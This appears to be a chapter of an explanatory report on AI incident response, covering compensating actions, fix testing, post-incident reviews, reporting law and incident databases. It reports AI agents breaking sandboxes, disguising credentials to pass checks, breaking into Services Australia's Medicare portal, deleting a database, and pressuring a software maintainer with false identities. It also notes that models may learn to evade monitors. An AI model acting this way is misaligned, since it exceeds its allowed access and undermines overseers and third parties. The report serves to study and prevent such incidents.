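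If the manager goes ahead, a second clerk should check the list before staff write to the customers to explain the mistake and how to object. Staff cannot unsend a letter if they wrongly ask an honest customer for £40. Microsoft similarly advises that software should take irreversible steps only after all the important checks have succeeded.

Staff also have to trace the error's effects in other systems. They can withdraw the bill to the kettle manufacturer and replace the cancelled order, but they cannot win back a customer who found no kettles in stock and bought one elsewhere.

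Finally, they record what they could not reverse: the £2,800, the late kettles and any customers who complained about the letters. Without this record, an accountant who later finds one of the 42 written-off refunds may start the investigation again.

### When the undo fails

A compensating transaction can fail too. Suppose a customer agrees to repay £40, but the connection drops after the shop's program sends the charge to her card. The program cannot determine whether the payment system received the charge, so trying again may take £80 from her, and giving up may leave the £40 unpaid.

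The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique number that the program attaches to the charge. If the payment system receives the same number twice, it charges the card only once. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that such keys can expire, after which the system may treat a repeated request as a new charge. Checking the account doesn't always help, because the first charge may still be processing.

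Zhu and colleagues tested two language models on simulated tasks with this kind of unclear result. The models provably completed 30 of 58 tasks with advice from a planning program, and 9 without it. In both cases, separate software blocked actions it classified as unsafe. The planning program had information on every way the simulated services might behave, so a real company should expect worse results.

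Other researchers want software, rather than the model, to work out how to undo an agent's actions. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe a program that logs every tool an agent uses and pairs it with an opposite, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If a step fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses the completed steps, starting with the latest.

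In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. An ordinary agent failed all three attempts, even when told to clean up after itself, while an agent with RAC succeeded twice. But with a more powerful model, the agent with RAC also failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to show which result is typical.

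A more serious weakness for the retailer is that when RAC cannot find an opposite for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Sending an email has no opposite but does have an effect, so the retailer should assume that such tools have side effects and send every action that uses them to a clerk. RAC also responds mostly to errors, and a wrongful refund doesn't produce one. It could still give staff a useful log of what to reverse.

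### Choosing a fix

Staff also have to remove the fault itself. The retailer has five main ways to do this, and the times below are rough estimates.

| Fix | Time needed | Likely side effects | How staff can tell that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions (the prompt) | Minutes to hours | Replies on other subjects may change | Run the failing case and ordinary cases many times |
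| Add a filter | Hours | It blocks some honest customers and misses new wordings | Run it on old conversations that staff have already judged |
| Remove a tool | Minutes | Nobody can use that function | Attempt the action and check that the payment system rejects it |
| Change the configuration, such as the refund limit or the help pages the assistant reads | Minutes to hours | Usually narrow, but other programs may depend on the old setting | Test cases on both sides of the limit, or questions about the changed page |
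| Retrain the model | Weeks, usually by the developer | Any behaviour may change | Repeat all the tests, then use a staged release |

Removing a tool is the easiest fix to verify, because the payment system either accepts a request or rejects it. But it denies refunds to 5,000 honest customers a day. Rewriting the instructions keeps the service running, but the model may not always follow them. The retailer can combine the two by removing the refund tool immediately and restoring it once the new instructions have passed their tests. Retraining makes sense mainly when the model fails in many different situations and the faster fixes don't work.

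Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a strict way to check a change. Staff freeze the new version, then run it and the old one on the same fresh cases. Before the test, they decide how much the new version must improve and how much worse it may become at anything else. If it passes, they release it to a few users first.

The cases have to be fresh for the same reason the lender tests its model on held-out loans. Lonkar designed the method for self-modifying agents and tested it only in a statistical simulation, but it suits changes made by staff equally well.

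### Testing a failure that comes and goes

Suppose a conversation leads to a wrongful refund 1 time in 50, and staff rewrite the instructions to fix it. If they replay the conversation 50 times and see no wrongful refund, this is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the old instructions would pass the same test 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50).

Staff should run the conversation many times with the old and new versions and compare the failure rates. Suppose the old version fails in 10 of 500 runs and the new one in 4 of 500. If the fix did nothing, each of the 14 failures was equally likely to happen with either version. The new version would then have four or fewer of them about 9 per cent of the time, so staff cannot yet rule out luck.

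| Runs of each version | Failures, old version | Failures, new version | Chance of a result this good if the fix did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 500 | 10 | 4 | 9% |
| 500 | 10 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 16 | 0.1% |

The last row shows a real improvement but not a complete repair, because the new version still fails in 0.8 per cent of runs. Even if it had passed all of 500 runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.6 per cent, by the rule of three.

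At a penny per conversation, running these tests 1,000 times costs £10. Nobody has to read the conversations, because a test copy of the payment system records whether the assistant paid.

The replay also has to recreate the original conditions, including the order record and the help pages as they were that day. Running the old version again is a good way to check that it does. If the old version used to fail in 2 per cent of runs and now never fails, the replay is probably missing something, and a clean result for the new version wouldn't show that the repair worked.

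The fix may also make the assistant too strict. Suppose staff run 1,000 test conversations in which the customer is owed a refund. The old version pays the refund in 980 of them and the new one in only 900. At 5,000 valid refund requests a day, the new version would turn away about 400 more honest customers daily to prevent ten wrongful refunds. The shop should reject this fix, even if it removes the fault completely.

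If the new version passes, the retailer can resume refunds for 10 per cent of customers. Before the fix, the two-stage review found 8.6 wrongful refunds a day. If the fix did nothing, the review would find about 0.86 a day at this lower volume, and the chance of finding none in four days would be only about 3 per cent. If the review finds none in four days, staff can reasonably widen the release.

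### Building repair into the agent

Agents can also carry out some repairs themselves. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks for incidents after each step an agent takes. Each rule is written in ordinary English and specifies the tool that triggers a check, the incident to look for, and the repair steps. One rule applies when an agent runs code. If the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it must delete the copy and check that no others remain.

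After the repair, AIR makes the agent abandon its task and write a new rule to prevent similar incidents. In later tasks, the agent checks its plans against this rule before acting, and AIR blocks any plan that breaks it.

The researchers tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5, with tasks designed to cause incidents. The table covers only tasks in which the agent did something unsafe.

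| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that the researchers scored |
| Does household tasks in a simulation | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) |

(Elsewhere the paper gives a repair rate of 92 per cent for the household agent.)

When the researchers removed the written repair steps and let the agent work out its own repair, the success rate fell from 92 to 81 per cent for household tasks and from 98 to 77 per cent for browser tasks. (The 98 per cent includes only incidents that AIR detected.) A company should therefore write its repair steps in advance, whether agents or people will carry them out.

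These results are encouraging, but they leave out the hardest repairs. The researchers did not score repairs in 18 of the 25 categories of code incidents, because they considered the effects irreversible. For example, an agent cannot restore a deleted file without a copy. Even a successful repair may come too late, as when an agent deletes an exposed file that someone has already read.

The researchers also wrote AIR's rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks, so the rules already covered what was being tested. The retailer could similarly write a rule for wrongful refunds, but it probably would not have thought of one for drying a wet kettle in the oven. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85 per cent for the code agent, and some of the repair steps were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

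The new preventive rules seemed to work well in one experiment, where household incidents fell from 67 in the first round to 5 in the second and 2 in the third. However, each round used the same 100 tasks, so the results don't show how well the rules would prevent unfamiliar incidents.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but by the rule of three, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent was enough to overwhelm the retailer's staff. AIR's checks also made safe household and browser tasks take at least 40 per cent longer, and they run only after each step, which is too late to stop a payment.

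### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it had repaired one of its models and returned it to limited use. The model could work on a problem for very long periods without help, and OpenAI had credited it with disproving a well-known mathematical conjecture. Staff were using it inside the company.

Earlier models usually gave up when they reached a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, staff told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised a credential to get past a security check.

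OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also found that the model tended not to retain instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. The new monitor evaluates the whole sequence of actions, and users can inspect a session more easily.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

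Outsiders could see only the posting on GitHub. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already read it and used the method in their own entries.

OpenAI is the only source for everything else, including the other failures, the pause, the effect of the new training and the results of the replay. It does not give the dates of the pause, the number of failures or the failure rates before and after the repair. Without those rates, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may behave differently in a replay, because of chance and because staff cannot recreate the conditions perfectly.

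OpenAI itself also decided which missed actions were low-severity. In one of them, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no harm because it happened to time out, so the lack of harm doesn't show that the action was low-severity.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* relies on OpenAI's account but gets one detail wrong. It reports that the model did not explicitly mention its attempt to reach the private solutions, whereas OpenAI says the model told the user that it was getting around the security check. This matters for the repair because a monitor can more easily catch behaviour that the model describes.

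In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the failures, but objects to the repair. He argues that if a model generally tries to get around restrictions, the company cannot rely on catching each attempt as the model gets better at making them. This is a strong objection to the monitor and to tests built from past failures. It applies less to the training, which was meant to change the model's behaviour, but OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the training changed it.

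The lack of serious problems after the model's return is also weak evidence, because OpenAI could overlook serious behaviour by its own agents. It published its account on the day it discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in, which it had missed for nine days. The break-in came from cyber tests, so it does not contradict what OpenAI reported about staff use of this model.

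## Reporting incidents and learning from near misses

The retailer has repaired its assistant and switched refunds back on, but it still doesn't know why nobody stopped the fault for 12 days. It can find out in a post-incident review, in which the people involved work out what happened and decide what to change. They should hold the review within a week or so, while they still remember what they saw and before the systems delete old logs.

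### The post-incident review

Staff first reconstruct the events from records. Suppose they find that an employee had shortened the assistant's instructions to make each conversation cheaper, and had deleted a sentence telling it to ask for the goods back, or for a photograph if they were broken, before paying a refund. A warehouse worker noticed on day 4 that parcels were missing, but he didn't know whom to tell. An accountant discovered the fault on day 10, and managers took two more days to agree to switch refunds off.

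An outage is easier to reconstruct because it usually triggers alerts when it starts. OpenAI's write-up of a June 2025 outage begins at 11.36 pm, when servers started losing their network connection and set off alerts, and ends with full service restored at 3 pm the next day. The retailer received no alert, so staff have to search backwards through the refund ledger for the first bad payment.

The employee's edit was the trigger, the event that started the failure. Reviewers also look for underlying conditions, the weaknesses that allowed the trigger to do so much damage. Here, nobody tested the new instructions, the warehouse worker had nowhere to report what he saw, and nobody on duty had the authority to stop refunds. If the retailer only restores the sentence, another careless edit can cause losses just as large.

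The review should assign each change to one named person, with a due date. Staff can use the growth formula to decide which changes matter most.

| Change | Wrongful refunds if it had been in place | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Test every edit before customers see it | 0, if the test caught the fault | £4,800 |
| Check paid refunds every day | 30 (one day to detect, two to decide) | £3,600 |
| Give staff an address for reporting oddities | 60 (four days to detect, two to decide) | £2,400 |
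| Let the duty manager stop refunds | 100 (ten days to detect) | £800 |

The savings overlap, so the retailer cannot add them up. But the table shows that the retailer should not spend most of the meeting on the two days of indecision, even if everyone is still annoyed about them.

Reviewers know how the incident ended, so the clues look more obvious to them than they did at the time. Slow post could have explained the warehouse worker's missing parcels. The timeline should therefore record what each person knew when they made a decision.

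Many software companies hold "blameless" reviews, in which they don't punish employees for honest mistakes. If the retailer sacks the woman who deleted the sentence, the next person to make such a mistake will probably keep quiet about it. Blameless reviews can also protect careless people, so the retailer might still discipline anyone who knowingly breaks a rule or hides a failure.

Finally, staff turn the failure into a permanent test. They take 20 conversations that ended in a wrongful refund, remove the customers' names, and run each one 100 times whenever anybody changes the model, the instructions or the tools. This costs £20, and if each conversation fails 1 time in 50, the test is almost certain to reveal the fault.

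The test will catch this fault if it returns, but not a different one. An employee who edits the instructions until the test passes may also fit them too closely to those 20 conversations. The retailer should hold out another 20 conversations that the employee never sees, as the lender does with some of its old loans.

### Near misses

A company can learn many of the same lessons from near misses as from incidents, without the losses. Suppose the payment program blocks 40 refund requests a day because they break a rule about price or date. Staff may ignore these blocks because the safeguard worked, but in each case the assistant tried to make a wrongful payment. If the number rises to 80 on the day of an edit, the edit is very probably responsible, because chance typically moves a count of 40 by only about six. The rise is much easier to see than ten extra wrongful refunds among 5,000 valid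 ones.

People can take a near miss as proof that the system is safe. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about its agents two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue.

Reports of near misses can also warn other organisations. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had internet access and some safeguards were switched off. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. The institute made the episode public on 4 August, so maintainers of similar projects could learn what to look out for.

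The same article proposes a common format for such reports, which would make those from different countries easier to compare. Each report would cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The retailer could also use the format for its own blocked refunds, with a clerk filling it in only for unusual ones.

Employees also need to feel safe reporting their own near misses. NASA has collected confidential reports from American aviation since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The regulator gives up some punishments to learn about dangers that would otherwise stay secret.

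### High-reliability organisations

The term "high-reliability organisation" comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who in the 1980s studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant with good safety records. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe five habits of such organisations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

| Habit | What it could mean at the retailer |
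|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff investigate a sudden rise in blocked refunds, even though the shop lost no money. |
| Reluctance to simplify | Nobody closes a review with "the AI hallucinated". They ask why the model had no instruction to request a photograph. |
| Sensitivity to operations | Managers read some of today's conversations as well as the monthly figures. |
| Commitment to resilience | Clerks practise processing refunds by hand before they need to. |
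| Deference to expertise | At three in the morning, the engineer who understands the fault can overrule a senior manager who doesn't. |

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, applied this research to AI in *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations* (2019). He argues that in high-risk work, the people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organisation. The AI system should watch for anomalies and near misses in its own behaviour, in the human team and in their surroundings. At the retailer, it might warn a manager that clerks have begun approving refunds in three seconds instead of two minutes.

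Dietterich also concludes that an organisation that cannot become highly reliable should not use AI in high-risk settings. His example is police face recognition. Across 15 deployments, South Wales Police correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but had 2,451 false alarms, so 91 per cent of the matches were wrong. More accurate face recognition will help only a little if the officers who stop people lack the time to check a match and the freedom to doubt it.

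Perrow, whose theory fits Knight Capital well, doubted that organisations can escape accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He thought an organisation could not meet the demands of both properties. In a complex system, people near a fault that nobody at headquarters foresaw have to improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for that, so everyone has to follow prepared orders immediately.

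The political scientist Scott Sagan found support for this view in the history of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes how, one night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. A faulty alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin then signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan also found that military organisations often failed to learn from near misses because they had reasons to hide them or treat them as successes.

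Supporters of the high-reliability theory reply that a good organisation can switch between the two ways of working. On an aircraft carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor who sees danger can stop a landing. They also claim that such organisations have fewer accidents, not that they have none.

The researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so their studies cannot show whether the five habits caused those records. Other organisations may have had the same habits and suffered a disaster anyway.

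How much the five habits help with AI systems depends largely on how fast a failure happens. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone's expertise to help. But a company preoccupied with failure might have checked beforehand what each of its tokens could delete. The habits are therefore most useful for slow failures and for setting limits in advance, and a company with fast agents also needs automatic stops.

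### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance's title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directed US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

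The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on their task or the measures that keep them under human oversight. A near miss must have posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system.

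An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. The deletion at PocketOS would count, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. A customer who tricks the retailer's assistant into paying a refund is arguably an attacker, so her refund would probably not count, even though the shop loses the same £40.

The voluntary incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying this particularly means unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". The agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers. National Law Review summarises the recommendations for each stage in detail.

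| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1 and 2) | Give agents only the access they need, and expect them to find any gaps. Build and practise fast ways to stop them. Start only when senior leaders accept the risk. |
| Detect (3 and 4) | Define what each agent may do. Monitor the model, its harness, the machines and the network. Keep agents away from the monitors and logs, and test the monitors by attacking them. |
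| Respond (5 and 6) | Preserve the model and the logs, including actions that the controls rejected. Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials they reached. |
| Recover (7) | Rebuild from clean versions. Check that the monitors and stop mechanisms work, and that the stronger controls would have caught the incident. |
| Report (8, 9 and 10) | Tell the organisations whose systems the agents compromised. Meet legal duties, share information voluntarily with NIST and NSA, and inform the public where appropriate. |

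Investigators should have people verify the key facts, and should also check them with models from a different family than the one involved in the incident. This reduces the risk that the investigating model shares the fault of the model that failed. Developers should avoid repairs that make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer punishes a model in training when a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of obeying the rule.

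The practices create no legal duties, but a National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A court might then ask the retailer why it kept no record of blocked refunds, although the agencies wrote them mainly for AI laboratories.

### Outside victims and agents' credentials

In the TechRadar article, Mitiga's co-founder objects that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and forgot the victims. He counts about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

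He also complains that the monitoring practice leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act in other companies' systems. The agencies tell a laboratory to revoke the credentials it controls, but stopping an agent does not invalidate a token it has obtained for the retailer's payment system, and only the retailer may be able to cancel that token.

His company sells security services to potential victims, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, and he overstates it somewhat. The agencies ask laboratories to notify outside parties, even those whose systems the agents only passed through. According to ExecutiveGov, they also refer readers to separate government advice on protecting identity tokens. But they give victims little guidance on what to do after receiving a notice, which the Australian government had to work out for itself.

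### Services Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research task about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to use published statistics, but it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the government agency Services Australia runs. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer".

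Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages presented to parliament. The portal held combined health care figures, not patients' records, and investigators have found no evidence that the agent reached any personal medical information. The harm was therefore limited, but the government learned of the breach very late.

| Period in 2026, Australian time | Length | What happened |
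|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Neither organisation noticed the breach until OpenAI reviewed old test and training runs. |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but did not tell Services Australia. |
| 10 to 11 September | 36 hours | OpenAI's email lay unread in an inbox for tips from the public. |
| 11 to 19 September | 8 days | Services Australia confirmed the weakness, and the news reached the prime minister's office. |

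OpenAI recorded the breach no later than 12 August and may have known about it slightly earlier. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

During the 83 days before the email, Services Australia had no reason to repair the weakness, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Evidence may also disappear, because companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga executive. If Services Australia did the same, it would have deleted its 19 June logs on 17 September, six days after its staff opened the email.

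OpenAI's account was inaccurate despite the delay. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia to say it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said that the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). If the agency had relied on the email, it might have left the stolen credentials in use.

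OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned it is better "to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). This is the right lesson as long as the company marks the first notice as provisional and corrects it quickly.

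Kwon also said OpenAI had used a general inbox because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had since introduced real-time monitoring of models in training, which he said had allowed it to report another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

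The improvement supports faster detection and faster notice. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on the day it recorded the June breach, the agency would still have heard about it 54 days late. Services Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

OpenAI has been slow to disclose other events too. It took nine days to discover and report its role in the break-in at Hugging Face. It also discussed what it calls the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had reported on it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI said, fairly, that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by AI. Even without one, a company can tell an organisation that its agent has broken in.

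### What the law requires

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others, while an incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority. Sharing is usually voluntary, but laws increasingly specify what companies must report.

These are the main AI-specific rules in the European Union, California and New York, as they stand in early December 2026.

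| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No practical effect until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
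| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
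| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so if a lender's own model illegally refused loans to women, the lender would have to report it. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and Article 73 depends on them.

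A deployer that finds a serious incident in someone else's high-risk system will have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authority. This duty is also postponed.

The retailer's assistant is not on the high-risk list, so if it told a customer to dry a wet kettle in the oven and she got an electric shock, the retailer would not have to report that under Article 73. The EU's reporting rule therefore covers the narrow model, which is easier to test, but not the open-ended assistant. The EU had reasons for this choice, since a credit score can seriously harm many people, but the list does little to show which systems will fail in unexpected ways.

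Older laws still apply to AI incidents. For example, if a retailer's AI assistant shows one customer another's address, the retailer has 72 hours under European data protection law to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The separate duty in Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that violate it. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025. Those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice accept reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

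California's reporting rule covers a narrow set of events. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control or model theft that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. New York largely follows the same approach.

The Medicare breach injured nobody and would probably not have met California's definition. If it had, the 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired around 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because both start only when the company learns of the incident.

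Companies have an incentive not to look for old incidents, because they only have to report the ones they find. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its past runs, and it drew heavy criticism for what it found. Lawmakers could require companies to monitor and review their agents, and punish late reporting more severely than the discovery of an old incident.

More reporting rules may follow. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. Information Age reports that Australia's government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure.

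### What a deployer needs to hear from its supplier

Under all four rules in the table, reports go to governments. None of the rules ensures that the retailer will hear about a fault in the model behind its assistant. The EU does require developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them, but the retailer won't learn from such general documentation that yesterday's update has a new fault.

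Suppose the developer discovers that an update makes the model approve refunds it should refuse, then waits 29 days to tell its customers, as long as OpenAI waited to tell Services Australia. At ten wrongful refunds a day, the delay costs the retailer £11,600. A hundred shops using the model in the same way would lose £1.16 million in total.

The retailer's contract should therefore require advance notice of model changes, as well as incident notices and access to evidence. The retailer also needs to know how long the supplier keeps the assistant's records. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop said that vendors may control the technical records, the documentation and the means of repair. They also warned that buying through official purchasing channels can limit access to information during an incident. A retailer that buys through a reseller may have no direct contract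 with the developer.

A small retailer cannot negotiate much with a large AI developer, so standard contract terms or legal duties would help it more than advice to bargain harder. It can still make itself easy to reach by publishing a security contact address and having someone check it every few hours, so that a warning does not go unread for a day and a half.

According to NIST's report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, participants wanted common formats for incident reports, better ways to preserve evidence, and records of an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. They also recognised that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain sensitive information, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The retailer could limit this problem by encrypting conversations and deleting each one after a few months unless it concerns a refund under investigation.

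Besides revising its incident guidance, NIST plans to form a community of companies, researchers and public bodies to exchange lessons. It may also update its guides to keeping logs and sharing information about threats. In Congress, Senator Edward Markey has proposed a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, but it could examine failures that companies might prefer to review privately.

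### What incident databases can show

Public databases collect reports of AI failures from many organisations. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Medicare breach, with a date, a short description and links to five reports. A company can use such entries to find failures it had not considered and write tests for them. The retailer might read about the Medicare case and check whether its own assistant looks for another way into a database after the first request fails.

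The number of entries says much less about how common failures are. A rough formula explains why:

recorded incidents = amount of use × failure rate × share noticed × share published

Suppose that in one year companies use agents twice as much, the agents fail half as often per task, people notice the same share of failures, and journalists publish three times as large a share of the failures people notice. The database then records three times as many incidents (2 × 0.5 × 1 × 3), even though each task is less likely to fail. Conversely, if companies stop disclosing failures, the count may fall while the systems get worse.

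The number of incidents in a database also depends on what the people running it count as an incident. In July 2026, a global outage made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable. According to the automatically generated explanation in the OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), this was a malfunction, but the outage itself did not cause harm as the OECD defines it, although a company that depended on Codex that day might consider it harmful.

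People who agree on the definition can still divide events into incidents differently. The Mitiga executive counts about 30 cases that the four laboratories disclosed, but he puts the total at probably more than 80 based on his tally of laboratory reports and documented instances. One database entry may cover a single break-in or a large phishing campaign with many victims.

To estimate how often failures occur, researchers also need to count the cases in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of its 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent, but that rate applies only to agents with internet access and reduced safeguards. The retailer can calculate a more useful rate for its own assistant by dividing the number of wrongful refunds it has found by the number of conversations it has checked.
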